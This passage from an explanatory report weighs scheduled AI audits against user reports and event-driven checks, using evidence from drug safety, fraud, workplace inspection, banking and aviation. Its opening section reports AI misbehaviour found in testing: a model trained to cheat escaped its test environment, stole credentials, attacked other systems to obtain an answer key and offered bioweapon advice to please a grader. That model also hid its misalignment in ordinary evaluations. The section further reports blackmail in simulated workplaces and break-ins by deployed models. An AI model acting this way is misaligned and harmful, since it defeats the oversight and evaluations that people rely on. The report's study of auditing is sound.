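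Auditors did better with models that made no effort to hide. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested Anthropic's standard audit on models trained to sabotage the company but not to conceal it. A person working with an automated auditing agent identified all three saboteurs and didn't flag either of two harmless models. With only three saboteurs, the true detection rate could be as low as 37%, at 95% confidence. Treutlein and colleagues conclude that the audit would detect overt sabotage by current Claude models. The result is much less reassuring about a model that behaves badly only in particular situations.

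Anthropic produced such a model, called Hacker-Opus, later in 2026 by training it on 80 sets of tasks that researchers knew it could cheat on. It learned to cheat, and in simulations it broke out of its test environment, stole credentials and attacked other organisations' systems to obtain an answer key. It was also willing to give advice on making biological weapons if that would satisfy a grader. But it seemed well aligned in tests without an obvious grader or a high score to gain by misbehaving, and the researchers found its misalignment very hard to detect with normal behavioural evaluations.

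The hidden fault in Hacker-Opus was deliberate, but Anthropic had a similar failure with a real model. Anthropic writes that its pre-release audits gave no warning of misalignment as severe as Mythos 5 showed in the malicious package incident. Those audits had never included a cybersecurity exercise that gave mixed signs of being real and could not be solved within its permitted limits. Anthropic later built such a test, and Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs.

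At a rate of 82%, two runs would have had a 97% chance of exposing the behaviour. The earlier audits lacked the right scenario, and repeating them every quarter would not have added it. The 82% is probably higher than the rate in ordinary use, because the automated auditor tries to provoke bad behaviour. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, took such actions in 31% and 33% of runs, and only after stating that they believed the environment was simulated, which it was.

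Repeating the same tests can also make a company look safer than it is. Anthropic had reported substantial progress on an older set of tests in which models resorted to blackmail. Researchers then tried a wide range of new simulated workplaces and found other concerning behaviour. A scheduled audit that repeated only the blackmail tests would have recorded an improvement and missed this other behaviour.

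These exercises may also overstate how well auditors find faults in real audits. Participants know that someone may have planted a fault, and they have a few days set aside to look for it. An audit team on its sixth visit to a company where it has never found a problem may not search as hard.

### Which findings become public

The public record understates the share of faults that scheduled audits find. Users often complain in public, but when an internal auditor finds a fault such as an unattended alert mailbox, the company usually fixes it without telling anyone outside. Suppose audits find 40 faults and users find 20. If 5% of the first group and 80% of the second become public, the record will contain 2 faults found by audits and 16 found by users. Audits will appear to have found one ninth of the faults, although they found two thirds.

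Public reporting is also biased in the opposite direction, because a company has little reason to announce that an audit passed a system later found to have been faulty at the time. Nobody can count these audits from public sources, and we would need that number to calculate how sensitive audits are in practice.

Companies also influence what outside evaluators publish. Anthropic, for example, redacted parts of METR's October assessment. When METR wrote about OpenAI, it knew that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future. METR says this concern affected its judgement during drafting and redaction, but it stands by its conclusions.

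The law can add to the reluctance. Charnock and colleagues mention that an American court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach. A company that expects the same may prefer not to have its faults written down. Charnock and colleagues also point out that as long as assessments are voluntary, companies that agree to them take on legal and reputational risks that others avoid.

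Disclosures can also come in clusters. After OpenAI's announcement in July, Anthropic reported its own incidents, and in August a similar break-in by one of Meta's models became public. The faults at Anthropic, at least, were already months old, so a sudden cluster of reports may mean only that people have started looking for faults.

The table gives the time from the start of each fault to its discovery. The answers about a quarterly audit are judgements and assume that the audit covered the affected system and used the tests available at the time. The last column gives the confidence in each judgement.

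| Case | First detector | Delay | Would a quarterly audit have found it sooner? | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o's sycophantic update, April 2025 | Users | Three days at most | Almost certainly not | High |
| Three infrastructure faults at Anthropic, August 2025 | Users | Up to a month | Probably not, because existing evaluations missed them | High |
| Claude Code faults, spring 2026 | Users | Up to seven weeks | Probably not, for the same reason | Medium |
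| More false claims from chatbots, 2024 to 2025 | NewsGuard's monthly tests, as far as the public knows | Unknown | Unclear, because the developers may already have known | Low |
| Changed bias in a model with the same name | Facchini's repeat test | Up to a year | Yes, if the auditors repeated that test | Medium |
| Anthropic's break-in of January 2026 | Staff gathering transcripts for METR | Six to eight months | Probably, if the auditors searched old test records widely enough | Medium |
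| Anthropic's earliest break-in of April 2026 | A search prompted by OpenAI's disclosure | About three to four months | Probably, on the same condition | Medium |
| OpenAI agents' internet access, from May 2026 | An internal team | Days, then seven weeks before an effective response | No, but it might have brought the response forward | Low |
| Weaknesses in Anthropic's internal monitoring | METR's one-off review, March 2026 | Unknown | Impossible to tell without a start date | Low |
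| Mythos 5's reckless behaviour | Analysis after the break-ins came to light | Unknown | Probably not, because the tests lacked the right scenario | Medium |

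## Evidence from fields with longer records

The documented AI cases are too few to show how much scheduled audits add to other checks. Drug regulators, fraud examiners, workplace inspectors, bank supervisors and airlines have used both scheduled and event-driven checks for decades, and researchers have measured some of the results. For drugs and fraud, they have mostly counted how often each type of check was the first to find a problem. For workplaces and banks, they have compared inspected organisations with similar ones inspected less often or not at all.

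### Drug safety

Doctors and patients who suspect that a medicine has caused harm can report the harm to a regulator or the manufacturer. Regulators collect these "spontaneous reports" in databases and search them for safety signals, or signs of a possible new link between a drug and a harm. Manufacturers in Europe also submit periodic safety update reports at set times, which review the evidence on a drug's safety. Spontaneous reports are like complaints about the shop's refund agent, while periodic reports are closer to scheduled audits, though the manufacturer writes them and the regulator then assesses them.

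The most direct test of scheduled reviews took place in the United States. A 2007 law required the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to review the adverse reaction reports on each new drug 18 months after approval or once 10,000 people had used it, whichever came later. In *Assessment of the impact of scheduled postmarketing safety summary analyses*, Sekine, Pinnow and colleagues (2016) studied 458 newly approved products, 300 of which had received such a review. For 11 of those 300, or about one in 27, the review found a new signal that led to a change in the safety information on the label. Scheduled reviews accounted for less than 2% of the 713 safety-related label changes in the study.

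Congress abolished the requirement for these reviews in 2016. The FDA's guide to drug safety surveillance calls them "largely redundant" and an inefficient use of the agency's resources (FDA, 2024). The FDA ran the study itself and had an interest in ending the reviews, but a figure below 2% leaves little doubt that they added little.

The FDA's reviewers were reading reports that the agency already screened regularly. If the shop's auditors only reread old complaints, their work would probably be just as redundant. But they also try to get a $101 refund through and plant false requests, which produces evidence that complaints don't contain. The FDA study doesn't show whether these new tests are worthwhile. The law also called for only one review per drug, so the study can't show whether repeated reviews would have caught later problems.

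A European pilot also suggests that a second search of the same data finds little. The European Medicines Agency's *2025 Annual Report on EudraVigilance* (2026) describes how the agency had manufacturers of selected drugs search its database of suspected adverse reactions, which regulators were already searching. Between February 2018 and December 2025, the manufacturers sent 61 separate notifications of possible safety signals, and regulators confirmed one of them.

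Europe's periodic reports have a better record. *The role of Periodic Safety Update Reports in the safety management* (Ebbers, Mantel-Teeuwisse and colleagues, 2012) covers 70 reports on biological medicines from 2008 to 2010. For 26 of them (37%), assessors concluded that the official product information needed to change. The share was 15% for products more than ten years old and 46% for newer ones. Leaving aside two products that were already suspended, assessors did not conclude that any drug's risks had come to outweigh its benefits.

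A change that follows a periodic report doesn't prove that the report first revealed the problem, because the report compiles complaints and studies that someone may already have noticed. In research cited by Ebbers and colleagues, Alvarez and colleagues traced the earliest detection of 64% of a selected group of adverse reactions to periodic reports.

The same research shows that the share of reactions first found through periodic reports depends on the other monitoring in use. In EMA's *Validation of statistical signal detection procedures in eudravigilance post-authorization data* (2010), Alvarez's team applied a simple statistical screen to past spontaneous reports. The screen would have flagged 217 of 405 important reactions an average of 2.45 years before regulators raised them, flagged 79 later than regulators did, and missed 109 (27%). Periodic reports probably came first so often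 partly because regulators were not yet using such a screen. An AI company that improves its monitoring should likewise expect fewer problems to be found first by its audits. Because the screen missed so many reactions, the company would still need other checks.

European drug regulators now rely on both safety signals and periodic reports. In 2025 they assessed 60 confirmed signals, about 85% of which drew on the European Medicines Agency's (EMA's) database. Twenty-six of the signals led to new product information, and regulators referred eight others to upcoming periodic reports for further assessment. They also started 911 assessments of periodic reports, according to EMA's *Annual activity report 2025* (2026).

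Even the event-driven part of this system follows a schedule. Patients and doctors send reports at any time, but EMA produces statistical summaries for each substance every one, three or six months, and staff then look for patterns. The shop could easily do something similar by reading all its minor complaints together once a month. Five customers might each report a problem too minor to trigger a review, and only someone who read all five complaints would see a pattern.

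### Fraud

Every two years the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE) asks its members about frauds people committed against their employers. ACFE's *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026) covers 2,402 cases that members investigated between January 2024 and September 2025. Tips first exposed 43% of the cases, internal audits 15%, management reviews 13% and external audits no more than 3%. Employees supplied 55% of the tips and customers 21%.

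Audits also found fraud fairly late. Frauds exposed by surveillance or automated monitoring had typically lasted six or seven months. The median duration was 12 months for frauds exposed by both tips and internal audits, and 18 months for those exposed by external audits. External auditors may be left with the frauds that everyone else has missed, so these figures don't show that they work slowly. Their main job is also to judge whether the accounts are accurate, not to search for theft.

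The figures leave out frauds that nobody discovered and frauds that employees decided not to attempt because auditors were coming. Still, they are a good reason to set up a way for people to report problems before paying for more audits. Frauds at organisations with a formal reporting channel lasted a median of 11 months, compared with 17 months elsewhere. At the shop, an approver who knows that colleagues have stopped reading refund requests could report it in May, four months before the auditors arrive.

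But a tip requires a witness who understands that something is wrong and wants it to stop. When someone steals from an employer, there is often such a witness, like a colleague who sees a strange invoice. There may be none when the shop's payment block silently stops working. Audits may find a larger share of AI faults like this one than the 15% of frauds that internal auditors find, though nobody has measured this.

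ACFE also found that fraud losses and durations were 44% to 55% lower at organisations that used surprise audits, management reviews or proactive data monitoring. Deterrence may explain some of the difference, but organisations that hold surprise audits are probably better run in other ways too.

### Workplace safety

Safety inspectors usually visit dangerous workplaces, so comparing inspected workplaces with uninspected ones could make inspections appear to cause injuries. California partly avoided this problem by choosing some workplaces at random. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 randomly inspected workplaces with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not chosen.

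Levine (2012) told a congressional committee that the inspected workplaces had 9% fewer injuries and 26% lower workers' compensation costs. The researchers found no effect on jobs, wages, sales or credit ratings.

The same researchers later studied a much larger federal programme for workplaces with especially high injury rates. Arnold Ventures' *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Workplace Health and Safety Inspections* summarises the results for 13,251 workplaces that entered a lottery between 2001 and 2010. Those chosen for inspection had an average of 3% fewer injuries serious enough to keep someone off work over the inspection year and the next three. Inspectors visited only about 80% of the chosen workplaces, and the reduction at those they visited was 4%, or 0.8 injuries per inspection. The result narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance (p = 0.07). Each inspection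 cost the agency about $3,400, so if the estimate is right, it spent about $4,250 for each serious injury it prevented.

The second estimate deserves more weight because its study was much larger, though the programmes differed. Together, the studies suggest that inspections prevent some injuries, but perhaps fewer than the California result implied.

Neither study measures how many hazards the inspectors found. Injuries may have fallen because employers repaired those hazards or because managers became more careful in general. If the prospect of a visit made every workplace in the lottery safer, the comparison between chosen and unchosen workplaces also wouldn't show that part of the deterrent effect.

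The possible effect over four years is more encouraging than the hospital results described earlier, where mortality rose again after the inspectors left. A guard fitted to a dangerous machine can protect workers for years, but if the shop repairs its payment block, the next software update may remove it again. An inspection of an AI system may therefore have a shorter effect unless someone retests the repairs.

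### Banking

Banking provides the best evidence on how often to hold audits. American law requires supervisors to examine banks at least every 12 months, but sound banks below a certain size can qualify for an 18-month interval. Rezende and Wu (2013), in *Effects of Banking Supervision*, used this rule to compare very similar banks on either side of the size limit. The limit rose from $250 million in assets to $500 million in 2006, which helped them separate the effects of more frequent examinations from those of size. Rezende and Wu found that more frequent examinations raised profits and reduced loan losses and late payments.

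Of these studies, this one most closely matches the shop's choice between yearly and half-yearly audits, because both groups of banks had scheduled examinations and only the minimum frequency differed. It also measures what happened to the banks rather than how many faults examiners recorded.

Kandrac and Schlusche (2021), in *The Effect of Bank Supervision and Examination on Risk Taking*, studied a large loss of supervision among thrifts, a type of American savings institution, in several states. The thrifts lost it for reasons unrelated to their own condition. These thrifts made riskier loans, grew faster and became more likely to fail. Bank Director's *When All the Examiners Left* reports that their risky property investments rose by about 7 percentage points as a share of assets, compared with institutions that kept their supervision. The failures also cost more, partly because supervisors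 took longer to close insolvent thrifts.

Other studies also found benefits from supervision. *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser, 2020) compared the largest banks in each supervisory district, which get extra attention from supervisors, with similar banks elsewhere. The banks that got more attention had less risky loans but did not grow more slowly or earn less. *The Value of Regulators as Monitors* (Bisetti, 2019) found that reducing supervision of small banks lowered their value to shareholders.

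These results probably apply better to frontier developers than to the shop. A bank's managers can profit from taking more risk while other people bear some of the losses, and a developer racing competitors is similarly tempted to loosen its safeguards. The shop loses its own money when its agent overpays, so it needs less outside pressure to stop. Bank supervisors can also order changes at a bank or close it. An AI auditor who can only publish a critical report or send one to the board may have much less influence.

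Bank examinations also go out of date, though more slowly than AI audits. *Supervisory information and the frequency of bank examinations* estimates that an examination stops giving a useful picture of a bank after six to twelve quarters. The information ages faster at troubled banks and in years when the whole industry is struggling. This supports the earlier suggestion to audit more often for a while after a serious failure.

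### Aviation

Airlines used to overhaul many aircraft parts after a fixed number of flying hours, believing that this would keep worn parts from failing. In *Sometimes less is better*, Zabawski (2017) recounts that an industry group tested this belief in 1960 and found that scheduled overhauls did little for the reliability of a complex item unless one type of failure dominated. A complex item can fail in many ways and at many ages, so no single age is the right time to overhaul it.

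The best-known account of this work is Nowlan and Heap (1978), *Reliability-Centered Maintenance*, which United Airlines produced for the US Department of Defense. WBDG, a website on building design and maintenance, quotes the report's conclusion that a maintenance policy based only on a maximum operating age would have "little or no effect on the failure rate", whatever that age was. As airlines moved away from such limits, the number of items requiring fixed-time overhauls fell from 339 in the maintenance programme for the DC-8 airliner to seven in the programme for the later and larger DC-10.

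Some parts do become less reliable with age, but even then an overhaul may not help. Reliabilityweb's *US Navy Analysis of Submarine Maintenance Data* describes an air dehydrator that failed more often as it got older. An engineer compared past overhauls with the performance of a new unit and found that another overhaul would bring little improvement.

This history is sometimes a reason to distrust all scheduled maintenance, but Nowlan and Heap kept part of the schedule. As Chemical Processing's *Reliability-Centered Maintenance* explains, they described four scheduled tasks:

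- inspecting an item for signs that it is about to fail
- reworking it before it reaches an age limit
- discarding it before it reaches an age limit
- inspecting it for a failure that has already happened but that the operators can't see

An audit is comparable to the two kinds of inspection. At the shop, a growing queue of refund requests is an early sign that approvers may soon stop reading them, and a broken payment block is a failure that the operators can't see. The equivalent of a fixed-time overhaul would be to rewrite the agent's prompt or replace its model every six months, even if it worked well. The aviation evidence is a reason not to do this, especially since each change could introduce new faults and would make old test results less useful.

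The airlines could study many identical parts over thousands of flying hours and learn how each type failed before choosing a maintenance task for it. AI companies mostly can't do this. The shop has one agent, and its supplier may replace the model before the shop has seen enough failures to find a pattern. The shop can still consider whether each fault would show a warning sign to an inspector or stay hidden until someone tested for it. If neither applies, an inspection on a fixed date will do little good.

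### Finding problems and preventing them

Counts of who found a problem first leave out any problems that audits prevented. A scheduled audit can prevent problems if people behave better because they expect someone to check. It can also prevent them if preparing for the audit or acting on its findings leads people to repair weak controls.

Whether audits are worth their cost can depend on how many faults they prevent. Suppose faults cost a company $1 million a year and audits cost $60,000. The audits are the first to find 3% of the faults, the highest share that external auditors found in the fraud survey, and early discovery halves the loss from each one. That saves about $15,000, much less than the audits cost. If they also prevent 9% of faults, like the reduction in injuries in California, they save roughly another $90,000 and pay for themselves. At the 3% reduction in the federal study,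 they would save only about another $30,000, which is still not enough to cover their cost. The percentages come from very different fields, so the example shows only how much the answer depends on prevention.

The formula given earlier counts only the harm that audits avoid by finding problems sooner. If more frequent audits also prevent more problems, the best interval is shorter than the one the formula gives.

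Audits deter only people who can change their behaviour and who care about being caught. The shop's managers may keep enough approvers on duty if they know that auditors will examine a random sample of days. Karnofsky described regular reports as having a similar effect on Anthropic's staff. But an audit at the shop can't deter a software bug or an unannounced change by the supplier. Upkeep can help with some of those faults, for instance if the shop adds the nightly request for $101 while preparing for the audit.

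Nobody seems to have measured either effect for AI audits. A company with many AI agents could try by choosing at random which ones to audit this year, as in the safety inspectors' lottery. Next year, reviewers who don't know which agents were audited would judge the same number of real cases from each agent. Comparing only the number of reported faults would be misleading, because audits uncover faults that would otherwise go unreported.

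### Limits of the comparison

AI systems change much faster than most of what these inspectors examine. A drug's active substance normally stays the same while evidence about it accumulates, which may be why periodic reports on older products led to fewer changes. An AI agent can get a new model every few months. Brundage and colleagues estimate that some AI audit conclusions last only days or weeks, compared with at least 18 months for a bank examination. If AI auditors copied bank examiners' yearly interval, their technical findings might be wrong for long periods between audits.

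A single AI fault can also reach every user at once, whereas an unguarded machine injures people in one factory and a dishonest clerk steals from one employer. Suppose a supplier's model reveals a customer's address in 1 of every 5,000 conversations. A shop with 1,000 conversations a month will see about one leak every five months, but 2,000 such shops using the same model will see about 400 a month in total. Each shop might dismiss its one case as a fluke, while the supplier could spot the pattern quickly if the shops passed on their complaints. Drug regulators pool their reports for this reason, and the European Medicines Agency's database received almost 1.8 million in 2025.

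Inspectors in the older fields also have clearer standards. A safety inspector can check a machine against a regulation, and a bank examiner can check whether a bank has the capital the law requires. An AI auditor often has to help set the standard first, and another auditor might reasonably choose a different one. This makes it harder to tell whether an AI audit has found a problem, and companies can dispute the finding more easily.

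Only a few organisations can audit a frontier developer in depth, whereas the supervisors in the banking studies have an established profession and legal powers. If a law doubled the number of required audits before more people had trained to do them, each audit might become shallower. The banking studies found that banks suffered when examinations became less frequent, but they don't show that more frequent examinations would help if the same few examiners had to rush them.
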